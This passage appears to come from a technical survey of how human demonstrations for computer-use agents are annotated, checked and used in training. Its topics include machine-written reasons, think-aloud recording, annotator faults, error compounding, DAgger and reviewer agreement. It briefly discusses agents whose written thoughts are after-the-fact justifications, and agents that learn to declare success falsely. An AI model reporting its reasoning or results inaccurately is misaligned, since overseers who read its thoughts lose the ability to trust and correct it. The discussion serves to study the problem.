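Many developers now give a model the recorded action and have it write an explanation. In *GUI-Libra* (2026), the prompt for GPT-4.1 contains the action and a screenshot with a small red circle around the action's target. The model must explain in the first person why it would take that action, as if it were navigating, without referring to the hint. *CUA-Suite* adapts the AgentNet method to recordings of experts. For each step, Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes an observation, a thought, a description of the action and a reflection.

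*VideoAgentTrek* (2025) applies the idea to videos of people using computers. Some of these people explain aloud what they are doing, but under the prompt, speech is only a weak hint and the picture takes priority where the two conflict. This is a sensible way to keep the text consistent with the action, since a narrator may be talking about something else at that moment. It also means that the model's reading of the screen can override the person's own explanation.

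The practice extends beyond computer use. For *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), Google's Gemini wrote the reasoning for recorded drives using a camera image with the car's actual path drawn on it in red.

In *UI-Mate*, the model that adds the reasons has the same system prompt, history and set of actions as the agent. It writes a thought and a description for each recorded step in order, but it can't change the person's clicks or typed text. Automatic checks reject any output that contradicts the recorded action or reveals that the model had seen it. These rules preserve the person's actions and keep the data in the same format as the agent's own runs, but they don't establish that the person had the reasons given.

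*UI-TARS* (2025), on ByteDance's earlier agent, explains what can go wrong. A model that knows the action may write a thought that fits it on the surface but would not have led anyone to choose it. The remedy in *UI-TARS*, called thought bootstrapping, is to hide the action. An early version of the agent sees the instruction, the history and the current screen, and produces several thoughts, each followed by an action. The developers keep a thought whose action matches the recorded one. If c is everything the model sees and a is the person's action, this selects a thought r with probability

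p(r | c, a) ∝ p(r | c) × p(a | c, r)

The last factor is the probability that the model takes the person's action after writing the thought r, so the method favours thoughts that lead to that action.

The method has two weaknesses, one on easy steps and one on hard steps. On an easy step, such as clicking OK in a completed dialog, the model would take the right action whatever it had written, so the last factor is about the same for every thought and the selection filters out almost nothing. On a hard step, the early model may never produce the person's action within the permitted number of attempts. The method then yields no thought for the steps where an expert's reasoning would be most valuable.

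### Recording intentions from the person

Some designs collect evidence, during the session, of what the worker is trying to do. Gupta and colleagues give workers tasks already divided into subtasks. One example is to go to the website of Walgreens, an American pharmacy chain, search for coffee, filter for the brand Lavazza and for pickup, and open the most relevant product. The worker ticks off each subtask in the Chrome extension. If a subtask is impossible, for example because the filter doesn't exist, the worker makes a best attempt and leaves a note explaining the problem.

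The ticks show which part of the task each action belonged to, so Gupta and colleagues could cut the 36,000 human trajectories into 116,000 shorter ones, each with its own instruction. A language model also rewrites the full list of steps as three ordinary requests, ranging from a detailed one to "Find Lavazza coffee for pickup at walgreens." The same recording can then teach the agent to follow detailed directions or to work out the steps itself.

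However, the subtasks record the task writer's plan, which the worker only carried out. The thoughts for each step are still generated afterwards. Gupta and colleagues give the style and quality of these thoughts as one possible reason their human data improved the agent so little.

For its next agent, ByteDance recorded people's thoughts as they worked. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* describes a pilot study in which the developers tried to add reasoning to finished recordings. They judged this ineffective because they found it nearly impossible to reconstruct what the annotator had been thinking. They switched to a think-aloud method, in which annotators say what they are thinking while they work and software matches the speech to the actions on the screen.

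Experts were recruited to demonstrate complex tasks, and novices to attempt unfamiliar ones by exploring, making mistakes and searching the web. The novices provide the reasoning of a person who doesn't yet know what to do, which expert recordings tend to lack.

Psychologists have long used think-aloud studies, but these stayed small because researchers had to transcribe and code the speech by hand. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) automated both steps and analysed the speech of 640 people playing the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle. Their study suggests that transcription need no longer prevent researchers from collecting spoken reasoning on a large scale.

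After speech recognition, ByteDance uses language models to rewrite the transcript of what annotators said as coherent reasoning. A program then varies the language and enriches the chains of thought. Some editing is necessary, because people trail off, repeat themselves and say "this one here". But rewriting "hm, maybe under Insert?" as a confident plan removes the uncertainty that made the recording informative. ByteDance used the rewritten text in continual pre-training, an earlier and broader stage than supervised fine-tuning.

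For fine-tuning, ByteDance had annotators correct an agent while it was running. In an older method, described in *UI-TARS*, annotators corrected failed attempts afterwards, much as Xiaomi's annotators do. They also wrote the step that should follow the error. For example, if the agent had closed a page instead of bookmarking it, the next step was to reopen the page. The developers later judged this method inefficient because it revealed weaknesses only after the task had failed.

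In the live version, the annotator watches the task as a video stream from a virtual machine or an isolated browser, and accepts or overrides what the agent proposes at each step. ByteDance regularly updates both the agent and the set of tasks so that annotators spend their time on the agent's current weaknesses.

With live correction, a single trajectory can contain steps written by the annotator and steps written by the agent. The annotator writes both the thought and the action when overriding the agent, but only approves them when accepting its proposal. Accepting takes less effort than writing a replacement, so a tired annotator may let a mediocre step through. An annotator may also accept an action because the click is right, without reading the agent's reason closely.

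### Can the reasons be faithful to the person?

A "human" trajectory often consists of human actions and machine-written reasons. In one AgentNet example, the task is to add a Wikipedia description as a footnote. The annotator has copied the word "Travelers" from the document and clicks on a search box that contains "gpt". The person contributes one click at a pair of coordinates to this step, and Claude contributes a thought of more than 250 words. Since the loss covers every word of the thought as well as the click, most of what the model learns to reproduce in this step is Claude's prose.

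The thought is a reasonable explanation of the click, but parts of it are unlikely to be the annotator's. It includes a plan to type "Travelers Wikipedia" into the box, although someone who has just copied a word probably means to paste it. The thought also includes a claim that the click is the most efficient next action, but the annotator may have clicked on the box out of habit, without comparing alternatives.

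A model can sometimes infer why a person took an action, especially when the task leaves only one sensible route. It can't recover reasons that left no trace on the screen, such as a suspicion that a website was unreliable or a memory of how the program behaved last week. ByteDance's failed pilot supports this, although the evidence is the developers' judgement rather than a measurement. A better test would be to record people thinking aloud, have a model write reasons from the silent video, and count how often the two agree. This test would still be imperfect, because people don't put every thought into words and may work differently when they have to talk.

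If the only aim is for the agent to succeed, it may not matter that annotators didn't write the reasoning. A developer who wants the table on the slide needs text that helps the model choose the right action, and an orderly explanation may do this better than a person's half-formed thoughts. The OSWorld results give this view some support, since the reflective reasoning helped even though no annotator had written it. The source of the reasoning matters more when the aim is to learn how experts decide, because the written reasons may reflect the model's idea of the expert's work instead of the expert's own.

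A separate issue is whether the trained agent's thoughts reflect how it chooses its actions. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a test set for written reasoning, calls an explanation "faithful" if it represents the model's actual reasoning, even if it contains errors. An unfaithful explanation may be a justification made up afterwards. An agent's thoughts could be faithful in this sense without the agent being trained on a person's real thoughts.

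Training in fact reverses the order in which the data was made. In the data, the action came first and the thought was written to fit it. The agent has to write the thought first. For a step that counts towards the loss, the two parts are

−log p(r_t | I, history, s_t) − log p(a_t | I, history, s_t, r_t)

If the thought ends with a decision to click on the search box, the click is easy to predict, because the model only has to find the box. The stated decision can then guide the action, even though in the data it was written afterwards. The reasons given for the decision may still have no effect on the action. When the OpenCUA agent went to the Chrome Web Store by mistake, it described that step as the most logical next action, and it used much the same phrase for the steps that corrected the mistake.

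Gupta and colleagues report that their agent sometimes writes that it will type some text and press Enter, but then presses Enter without typing anything. Reasons added after the fact could encourage such errors, but this example doesn't show that they do, because most of the agent's training data was synthetic.

The distinction matters to anyone who supervises an agent by reading its thoughts. *ScaleCUA* (2025), which describes agents that can work with or without written reasoning, recommends including it, partly because people can use it to analyse failures. But a thought can help explain a failure only if it had some influence on the action. Developers can test this by changing the thought while keeping the screen the same. If the agent clicks in the same place whatever the thought contains, reading it won't explain the click.

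## What goes wrong in human trajectories, and what does an error cost?

People who demonstrate tasks sometimes fail, reach the result by a poor route or describe their actions incorrectly, and the recording software adds more faults. Supervised fine-tuning trains the agent to copy good and bad actions alike, so the agent learns these faults unless someone removes or marks them.

### The faults

The most obvious error is that the annotator doesn't reach the goal. In the slide task, someone might insert a table with two rows and five columns instead of five rows and two columns, and still report success. Sometimes the task can't be completed at all. Gupta and colleagues had language models write many of their tasks, and some of these combined search filters so strictly that no product on the website matched.

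An annotator can also reach the goal by luck. Someone who can't find the Insert menu might click on unlabelled icons until one opens the table dialog. The slide ends up correct, but nothing on the screen gave the annotator a reason to click that icon. Sometimes the goal is already met at the start, and Sun and colleagues tell their model judge to accept a trajectory if the setting the annotator had to turn on was already on.

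Annotators take detours more often than they succeed by pure luck. Gupta and colleagues suspect that people explore more on unfamiliar websites, which makes their trajectories longer and noisier. They also point to scrolling, because their workers scrolled by varying amounts while their automated agent always moved by one full screen. A short scroll isn't a mistake, but the model has to predict its length and has little on the screen to predict it from.

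The instruction may be vague or may not match the recording. If it asks only for "a table" and the annotator made one with five rows and two columns, the model learns to pick dimensions that nobody requested. Sun and colleagues therefore had reviewers at Meta judge separately whether the goal made sense and whether the trajectory achieved it.

Recording programs lose events too. If the program misses the click on "Table", the history jumps from an open menu to a dialog that no recorded action opened. A missing screenshot can do more harm, because the program may pair a correct action with the wrong screen. Sun and colleagues' data has a field that flags missing steps, and they removed incomplete trajectories from Android in the Wild before training on it.

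Some annotators don't know the most efficient way to do a task. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators may not have known the best method, such as a keyboard shortcut or a short script. Reopening a closed browser tab takes one step with Ctrl+Shift+T and several through the history menu. The longer route is valid, but it gives the agent more chances to make a mistake. In specialist work, an annotator who lacks expertise can produce a wrong result that looks right, such as a tidy spreadsheet that uses the wrong accounting rule.

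### Faked work and undisclosed AI use

Annotators may also fake the work or hand it to an AI tool. Inc. magazine reported in June 2025, citing internal documents, that unqualified contributors had flooded a Scale AI project for Google with spam. Scale disputed the report and said its safeguards removed spam before anything reached customers. Workers on projects for well-paid professionals may use AI tools too. The retail expert, for example, told Dzieza that she used chatbots to write her tasks.

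Estimates of how many people do this are older and come from a different kind of work. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) asked crowdworkers to summarise research abstracts and estimated that 33% to 46% of them used a language model. The study was small, and summarising is unusually easy to hand to a model. Workers recording agent trajectories still have to operate the software, so these figures can't be used as a rate for them.

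A chatbot can still make many of the decisions in a recorded session. The annotator might describe the task to it on a phone and follow its directions. The recording would then show a person's clicks and hesitation, but the plan would be the chatbot's. Such a trajectory may be good enough for teaching an agent to insert a table. But the developer paid for a record of how a person works, and the chatbot's approach may have the same weaknesses as the agent in training.

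Rules meant to raise quality can encourage padding. AgentNet's annotators needed tasks of more than 15 steps, so an annotator whose task took only 12 had a reason to add a few pointless clicks.

### How many trajectories fail?

Sun and colleagues had human reviewers check 20,000 trajectories drawn at random from Android in the Wild, and 84% had reached their goal. If the sample is representative, about 114,000 of the dataset's 715,000 trajectories failed. In DigiData, their own dataset, 94.6% of trajectories reached the goal before any filtering.

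DigiData's tasks are longer than Android in the Wild's, so the gap in success rates understates the difference in risk per step. If every step carries the same independent risk of ruining the task, Android in the Wild's 84% success rate over an average of 6.5 steps implies a risk of about 2.6% per step, and DigiData's 94.6% over 9.2 steps implies about 0.6%. The two success rates may not be comparable, however, because human reviewers judged the Android in the Wild sample, whereas DigiData's filter kept a trajectory if either a model judge or a human accepted it.

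Sun and colleagues removed 5.3% of their raw trajectories and describe the remainder as 100% successful. That figure is guaranteed, because the procedure that judged success also decided which trajectories to remove. Failure isn't always a sign of carelessness, since even human experts completed only 90.1% of the tasks on the benchmark that accompanies DigiData.

### Why length matters

These rates describe final results, and a trajectory can succeed despite a wrong step in the middle. If 2% of steps are wrong and the errors are independent, the share of 20-step trajectories without any error is

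0.98^20 ≈ 0.67

The same error rate leaves about 90% of five-step trajectories clean, but only 36% of 50-step ones. Annotators therefore have to be more accurate on longer demonstrations to keep the share of clean trajectories constant. Real errors tend to cluster, because a confused person makes several in a row. Clustering leaves more trajectories clean for the same overall error rate, so 67% is probably a low estimate.

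A check on the final result catches only the errors that ruin the task. If one wrong step in four does so, the check rejects about 10% of the 20-step trajectories, and about 26% of those that pass still contain at least one wrong step. The share of wrong steps in the data falls only from 2% to 1.5%. The one-in-four figure is an assumption, but the check will miss errors whenever people can correct their slips or finish the task despite them.

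### How the trained agent's errors compound

Even if the demonstrations are all flawless, the trained agent won't copy them perfectly. Its first mistake can take it to a screen that no demonstrator saw, where it may make another mistake because it has no example to follow.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting cost can grow with the square of the task's length. Let e be the probability that the agent departs from the expert in a state that the expert would visit, and let T be the number of steps. The chance that the first departure comes at any particular step is at most about e. In the worst case, the agent never recovers, so a departure at step t makes that step and all the later ones wrong. Adding up the possibilities gives

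e × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = e × T(T + 1)/2

which is of the order of eT². If the agent could always return to the expert's path at once, the expected number of wrong steps would be only eT. The table compares the two cases for an agent that departs from the expert at 2% of steps.

| Steps in the task | Expected wrong steps, immediate recovery | Expected wrong steps, no recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
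| 20 | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| 40 | 0.8 | 12.8 |

Language-model agents do drift in this way. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) converts agents' trajectories into numerical representations and compares them with the expert's. The states an agent reaches move further from those in its training data as the trajectory goes on.

After a mistake, the web agent built by Gupta and colleagues sometimes repeats a click or scroll that has had no effect. Starting afresh helps more than carrying on. On WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, the agent succeeded on 86.2% of tasks when it had three separate attempts of up to 30 steps, and on 78.2% when it had a single attempt of up to 100 steps. Part of this advantage comes from a model judge picking the best of the three attempts, which would help even if errors didn't compound.

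Most agents nevertheless do far better than the worst case. In tests by Sun and colleagues, one agent's actions matched 70.7% of the steps in human demonstrations of the benchmark tasks. If every mismatch had made the task fail, the agent would have completed about 4% of nine-step tasks, but it completed 42.1% of the benchmark. Many of the mismatches must have been valid alternatives or mistakes the agent recovered from.

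### DAgger: labelling the agent's own mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The developer first trains an agent on ordinary demonstrations. The agent then attempts tasks, and the expert labels every state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The developer adds these labelled states to the earlier data, trains a new agent on all of it and repeats the process. In early rounds the expert can take some of the actions, so that a poor agent doesn't fill the dataset with states that a better one would never reach.

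For example, if the agent opens the picture dialog instead of the table dialog, the expert labels that screen with a click on Cancel. Ordinary demonstrations would include this screen only if an annotator had made the same mistake.

The method replaces the quadratic cost with one on the order of uTe, where e is the error rate on the states the agent itself reaches and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A wrong number in a dialog has a small u, because the expert can retype it. If the agent permanently deletes the presentation, u may be as large as T, and the advantage disappears. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game with a human expert and on Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the expert.

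Using human experts is laborious because they have to judge every screen in trajectories they didn't choose, and do it again after each round of training. The corrections at Xiaomi and ByteDance follow the same principle but take less work, because annotators supply an action only where the agent goes wrong.

Recent versions for language models replace the person with a stronger model. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, the agent in training starts a programming task and an expert model takes over partway through. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) describes a method that switches between a smaller and a larger model from turn to turn and trains the smaller one on the larger one's actions. The method consistently improved the performance of agents with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters on held-out programming tasks.

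### When the quadratic cost is avoidable

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that plain imitation can avoid the quadratic cost under certain conditions. With n demonstrations, the agent's shortfall satisfies

J(expert) − J(agent) ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

J is the expected total reward, R is the largest total reward a task can give, and |Π| is the number of policies (rules for choosing actions) the model could learn. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

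The number of steps doesn't appear in this formula. If the only reward is 1 for completing the task, then R is 1 and the bound is the same for 20 steps as for 200. If every step can earn a reward of 1, then R equals the number of steps, T, and the bound grows in proportion to T rather than T².

The proof relies on the fact that the agent and the expert pass through the same states until they first disagree. The chance that they ever disagree is therefore the same whichever is in control, so training on the expert's states is enough to limit it. The supervised fine-tuning loss suits this purpose because lowering it makes the whole recorded sequence of actions more probable.

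Ross and Bagnell's result still stands, since it starts from a given error rate per step. Foster and colleagues start from a number of demonstrations instead, and need four conditions for the bound above:

- Training uses the logarithmic loss.
- The model is able to represent the expert's behaviour exactly.
- The model uses the same parameters at every step, so that |Π| doesn't grow with the length of the task.
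- The expert always takes the same action in the same state.

Fine-tuned language models meet the conditions on the loss and the parameters. Human annotators clearly don't meet the last condition, since two people, or the same person on different days, may take different routes from the same screen. Annotators also act on things the agent can't observe, such as a file they remember opening yesterday. When they do, even a very large model couldn't match them exactly.

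When an expert's choices vary, the shortfall may shrink only with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. If rewards also come at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with T². Foster and colleagues prove that no imitation method avoids this in general, even if it can query the expert.

However, the slow term in the bound depends on how much the quality of the expert's choices varies. It vanishes if annotators only switch between equally good actions, such as opening a dialog with the keyboard or the mouse, but grows if they mix good actions with bad ones. The theory therefore gives a reason to worry more about mistakes than about differences in style.

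DAgger's advantage over plain imitation is also less certain than the early theory implied. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that querying the expert can't improve on behaviour cloning in the worst case. Foster and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for models that share parameters across steps, even where mistakes are recoverable. They accept that querying the expert probably helps in practice, for reasons the theory doesn't yet capture. In their experiments on a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the imitator's shortfall didn't grow with the length of the task, but the experts were trained programs, which behave far more consistently than a group of contractors.

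### Discard flawed demonstrations, or keep them with the errors marked?

Discarding every trajectory that contains an error is simple but wasteful. At an error rate of 2% per step, it removes a third of all 20-step trajectories, and most of the steps it discards are correct. It also shifts the dataset towards shorter tasks. If a dataset starts with equal numbers of 10-step and 50-step trajectories, the longer ones make up only about 31% of what remains. The agent loses examples of the long tasks it most needs to practise, and nearly every example of someone noticing and fixing a mistake.

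Most developers discard less than this. Sun and colleagues remove trajectories that miss the goal but keep the detours and corrected slips in the rest, so training treats those slips as good actions to imitate. Wang and colleagues also keep flawed trajectories, but they exclude the marked errors from the loss. An agent trained this way may even do better than its demonstrators, because it isn't trained to imitate those errors.

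Research on robots suggests that keeping only successful demonstrations isn't enough. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar and colleagues (2021) collected successful demonstrations from six operators and graded the operators as worse, okay or better. Robots generally learned more from the better operators than from the worse ones, even though a check on the final result would have accepted both groups' demonstrations. Clumsiness may matter more for a robot arm, which copies continuous movements, than in software, where a click anywhere on a button has the same effect. Gupta and colleagues also suspect that detours weaken their human data for web agents, but they didn't test this by removing the detours.

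There is also no clean test of whether marking the errors helps. Wang and colleagues report a gain from reflective reasoning, but they changed the written thoughts as a whole. To isolate the effect of keeping errors, a developer would have to train one agent on the marked trajectories and another on an equal number of error-free ones, with the same style of reasoning in both.

Marking also has limits that a better marker wouldn't remove, because people make different mistakes from agents. An annotator may mistype a number and correct it, but rarely clicks a dead button ten times, so human recoveries leave out many of the states in which agents get stuck. Corrections made on the agent's own attempts cover those states better, as we would expect from the reasoning behind DAgger.

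Whether to keep, repair or discard a faulty trajectory depends on the fault. A slip that the annotator noticed and corrected is worth keeping if the wrong step is marked. A trajectory that never reached its goal doesn't show a completed recovery, but its early steps may be usable. If the recording lost a screenshot or the instruction describes a different task, the trajectory needs repair before it is used. Faked work should be discarded because nobody can tell which steps were a real attempt at the task.

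## How are trajectories checked, and how far can the checks be trusted?

Most projects check for faults at several points, from hiring annotators to reviewing the finished dataset, so that developers can repair, mark or discard faulty trajectories. The people and models that do the checking also make mistakes, so a dataset that passes their checks can still contain many bad trajectories.

### Screening, training and the qualification test

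For *OSWorld-Pro*, a test set in which people label each step of an agent's work, NVIDIA's vendor hired only people with a bachelor's degree and at least six months of experience annotating computer-use agents. Candidates took an English test, a Linux test after compulsory training, and a trial in which they labelled two sample tasks. The project compared their labels with trusted answers. Tasks that involved code or the terminal went to a separate pool of technical annotators.

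Other projects need people who know a particular product. *SCUBA* (Dai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 300 tasks in Salesforce's customer-management software. The annotators learned the software and the recording tools, passed a test, and then read a tutorial on each type of task before performing it.

Sun and colleagues trained more than 100 contractors to review DigiData, their phone dataset. The contractors first practised on other datasets, such as Android in the Wild. Meanwhile, the research team labelled some DigiData trajectories itself to make a gold set, a collection of items with trusted answers. The contractors had to pass a qualification test on this set. They lost points for each mistake, and the penalties were larger in training than in later production work.

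| Reviewer's mistake | Points lost in training | Points lost in production |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing answer on whether the trajectory reached its goal | 16 | 11 |
| Wrong or missing answer on whether the goal makes sense, or on the cause of a failure | 16 | 11 |
| Wrong or missing label for a step, such as whether it was accurate or essential | 8 | 5 |
| Writing that makes an explanation hard to understand | 4 | 2 |

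In production, a reviewer loses 11 points for a wrong verdict on the whole trajectory, slightly more than for two wrong step labels. The penalty in the table is the same for accepting a failed trajectory as for rejecting a good one, although the first mistake puts a bad example into the training data and the second only wastes a recording.

A short qualification test does not reliably separate good reviewers from weaker ones. If the test has 20 items and a pass mark of 18, a reviewer who is right 90% of the time has about a 68% chance of passing, and one who is right 80% of the time still has a 21% chance. With 100 items and a pass mark of 85, the chances are about 96% and 13%. If 95% of the gold items are successes, someone who accepts everything scores 95%, so a useful gold set needs a much larger share of failures than the real data has. Mistakes in the gold set are worse, because reviewers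 who make the same mistakes are then more likely to pass.

### Review and rework

Wang and colleagues had people grade every AgentNet task as rejected, ok, good or excellent. The grades reflect how clear the goal was and how much the task added in diversity and complexity. They don't measure whether each click was right, so an "excellent" task can contain wrong steps. The project relies mainly on the reflector model to find those. It had 24,095 uploads before verification and published 22,625 tasks, which suggests the checks removed about 6%.

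Staff also rejected recordings that contained private information, and GPT-4o scanned for anything they had missed. It sometimes wrongly flagged a recording because it showed a password box, even though nobody had typed in it. A person could usually see that the box was empty.

When a reviewer rejects a SCUBA recording, Dai and colleagues give the task to a different annotator, who is less likely to repeat the original misunderstanding. But the first annotator may never learn what went wrong unless someone passes on the reviewer's reasons.

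Review doesn't guarantee an efficient demonstration either. In one SCUBA task, the annotator opened the Reports page by searching for "Reports" in the app launcher. This route was correct and matched the tutorial. An agent working without the demonstration clicked the Reports tab, which was already on the screen, but when given the demonstration, it took the longer route too.

*OSWorld-Pro* pairs each annotator with an experienced reviewer. At first, reviewers read the annotator's labels and commented on them. They explained particular mistakes well but found it hard to give thorough feedback on work that took between 5 and 20 hours per task, so NVIDIA now has the reviewer label the whole trajectory without seeing the annotator's labels. Software highlights where the two differ. If they disagree on more than 5% of the steps, which means three steps in an average trajectory of 55, the annotator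 has to redo the work.

Blind labelling doubles much of the work, but it removes the temptation to simply approve the existing labels. In the later discussion, an annotator who must satisfy a reviewer may adopt the reviewer's opinion, so only the labels from before the discussion count as two independent judgements.

The project also banned annotators from using language models and checked for repeated patterns and suspicious working times. These checks should catch someone who pastes in a chatbot's answers within a few minutes, but they are less likely to catch someone who consults the chatbot, waits, and changes a few labels.

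### DigiData's two acceptance rules

A project needs a rule for turning several review verdicts into a decision. Sun and colleagues describe two such rules in the same paper.

In the process described in Sun and colleagues' main text, a model judge first examines every trajectory. Those it accepts go into the dataset without human review. Human annotators review the ones it rejects and can overrule it. Sun and colleagues therefore tuned the judge to accept few failed trajectories.

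The appendix describes human review of all trajectories. Two people examine each one, and it counts as successful only if both say so.

Sun and colleagues don't reconcile these accounts. They attribute the removal of 5.3% of the raw trajectories to the procedure in the main text, so that procedure is the better guide to how they filtered the published dataset. The appendix's rule may define what counted as a human verdict in that procedure, so that two people had to agree before a rejected trajectory could be restored. The rule may also apply to the sample from Android in the Wild, which went through the human review system. If so, the older dataset's success rate of 84% comes from a stricter test than DigiData's 94.6%. Either way, the accounts still conflict over whether people reviewed every trajectory or only those the judge rejected.

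The difference between the rules is large enough to matter. Take 1,000 trajectories, of which 946 are good and 54 are bad. Assume that the judge accepts 90% of the good ones and 2% of the bad ones, that a human reviewer accepts 97% and 10%, and that all their errors are independent. None of these rates is a measurement. If one person reviews what the judge rejects, the numbers kept are

good: 946 × 0.90 + 94.6 × 0.97 ≈ 943

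bad: 54 × 0.02 + 52.9 × 0.10 ≈ 6

If two people must both accept, the numbers are

good: 946 × 0.97² ≈ 890

bad: 54 × 0.10² ≈ 0.5

The last row of the table below combines the two rules, so that the judge goes first and two people must agree to overrule it.

| Rule | Good kept, of 946 | Bad kept, of 54 | Human reviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge first, then one person for its rejections | 943 | 6 | 148 |
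| Two people, both must accept | 890 | fewer than 1 | 2,000 |
| Judge first, then two people who must both accept | 940 | 2 | 295 |

The rule in the main text gives a bad trajectory two chances to enter the dataset. Six get in, five of them because the human reviewer wrongly overrules the judge. The appendix's rule discards 56 good recordings because a good trajectory can be rejected at either of two points. Real losses may also be less random than these, because a correct but unusual route is easier to mistake for a failure. A strict rule could then leave the agent with fewer examples of alternative methods.

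Under these assumptions, the combined rule is a strong choice. It loses six good trajectories and needs about a seventh as much human work as the two-person rule.

### What "100% after verification" means

Sun and colleagues report a success rate of 100% for the filtered data, which means only that every remaining trajectory passed the checks. A project could report the same figure using any of the three rules above, including the one that let in six failures.

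The figure also depends on what the checks count as success. DigiData's judge is instructed to accept a trajectory if the person followed the right steps but was blocked by something outside their control, such as a product being out of stock. It can also treat a file as saved if the person clicked the save button. These are reasonable ways to assess an annotator's effort, but an agent trained on these examples could learn to declare success when the product was never added to the basket.

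To estimate how many failures remain in the accepted data, a developer has to audit a random sample of it, using trusted reviewers who don't know the earlier verdicts. If an audit of n trajectories finds no failures, the true failure rate is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. After a clean audit of 300 trajectories, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as 1%, or about 1,500 trajectories in a dataset the size of DigiData. This bound assumes that the auditors never miss a failure.

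### Agreement between reviewers

Few projects have a trusted answer for every item, so they often measure how far two reviewers agree. The raw percentage can mislead. Two people who accept nearly everything will agree most of the time, even if neither of them looks at the screen. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items the reviewers actually agree on, and p_e is the share they would agree on by chance, given how often each says yes. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

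Suppose two reviewers check 100 trajectories and each accepts 90. They both accept 84, both reject 4, and disagree on 12. They agree on 88%, but they would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa is therefore 0.06/0.18, or about 0.33. If each had accepted only 50 and they had still disagreed on 12, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.76.

*OSWorld-Pro* measured agreement between annotators and reviewers before they saw each other's labels. Kappa was 0.987 for which subgoal a step was aimed at, 0.940 for whether the step completed it, 0.869 for whether the step made progress, and 0.847 for whether the subgoal was feasible. These values are high for such detailed work, and the guidelines help to explain them. Reviewers discard any task whose goal isn't perfectly clear, and a step may be aimed only at the current subgoal or the next one, which leaves few plausible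 answers.

High agreement between reviewers doesn't show that the labels are correct. Two reviewers who learned from the same faulty gold item will make the same mistake. In the slide task, both may see a tidy table, and a five and a two in the dialog, and miss that the annotator swapped rows and columns. Some faults, such as a file that failed to save, don't appear in the recording.

Shared blind spots also weaken the two-person rule. If each reviewer still accepts 10% of bad trajectories, but half of the ones they accept contain a fault that no reviewer could see, then both reviewers accept about 5% of the bad trajectories instead of 1%. In the example, about three of the 54 bad trajectories get through instead of fewer than one, and a third reviewer would hardly reduce the number.

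Repeating a measurement has the same limitation. Sun and colleagues had people evaluate one of their agents three times, and the success rate had a standard deviation of only 0.4%. The average is evidently stable, but it could be so even if the evaluators made the same misjudgements each time, or different ones that cancelled out.

### Finding the step where a failure began

If two people give different answers to a question with a single right answer, at least one of them is wrong. If they agree, they could still both be wrong.

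In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked people to find the origin of failures in 1,140 long agent trajectories from tasks such as programming and travel planning. In most of the trajectories, several agents with different roles worked together. For each failure, annotators named the role responsible and the step where the failure began, defined as the earliest step that introduces a decisive error that is never repaired.

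One of the trajectories shows why this is difficult. A traveller wanted a three-day trip for no more than $1,200. At step 73, the accommodation agent began to record nightly prices as if they covered both nights. It later recommended a flat at "$317 for 2 nights", although the correct total was $634. Other agents then checked the budget several times. One found and fixed a separate arithmetic error but left the price of the flat unchanged. With flights at $596, the trip cost $1,230 before food. The failure was visible in the final plan at step 220, almost 150 steps after the mistake.

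The annotators were 22 master's and doctoral students in computer science. They had practised on 100 trajectories and typically spent 30 to 40 minutes on each one. Some trajectories went to more than one person, which produced 310 pairs of independent answers.

| How the pairs compared | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same responsible role | 66.1% |
| Same step | 40.3% |
| Steps no more than five apart | 50.3% |
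| Steps more than 20 apart | 38.1% |

Most of the disagreements were large. Only 17% of the pairs that chose different steps were within five steps of each other, and pairs that blamed different roles were typically 42 steps apart. The annotators seem to have disagreed about why the failure happened, rather than about which step to mark for the same cause.

These figures set a minimum for the error rate. In 59.7% of pairs, the two people chose different steps, so at least one of them was wrong. Across all pairs, then, at least about 30% of answers were wrong. The true figure could be much higher, since people can also agree on a wrong step. This reasoning fails if a trajectory has several equally good answers, but then the question itself is flawed.

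Zhang and colleagues had two experts settle the disagreements, re-examined every trajectory, and dropped 60 of the original 1,200. This should have made the final labels better than the individual answers, but Zhang and colleagues point out that their agreement figures don't measure the accuracy of the final labels. In the main round of annotation, 747 of 1,041 trajectories had only one annotator, so errors in those labels could not show up as disagreements for the experts to notice.

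The result also matters for corrections like those Xiaomi collects, which start from the first key error in a failed attempt. If two annotators often disagree about which step that is, the agent's training depends on who was given the trajectory. The problem is probably smaller for phone tasks than in LongRCA Bench, where the average trajectory has 156 steps and blame may fall on several agents.

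Models find the task harder still. The best of six automatic methods matched the final label for the exact step in 24.1% of cases.

### Can a model judge replace the reviewer?

Judging whether a trajectory succeeded is easier than finding the source of a failure. Developers already use models to judge success on a large scale, especially to filter synthetic data. Sun and colleagues tested three judges on 229 successful and 327 failed attempts by phone agents. Each judge summarised every step in words, then decided whether the whole attempt had succeeded.

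| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 89% | 77% | 82% |
| Llama 4 Scout, fine-tuned on about 9,000 labelled attempts | 79% | 92% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 90% | 89% |

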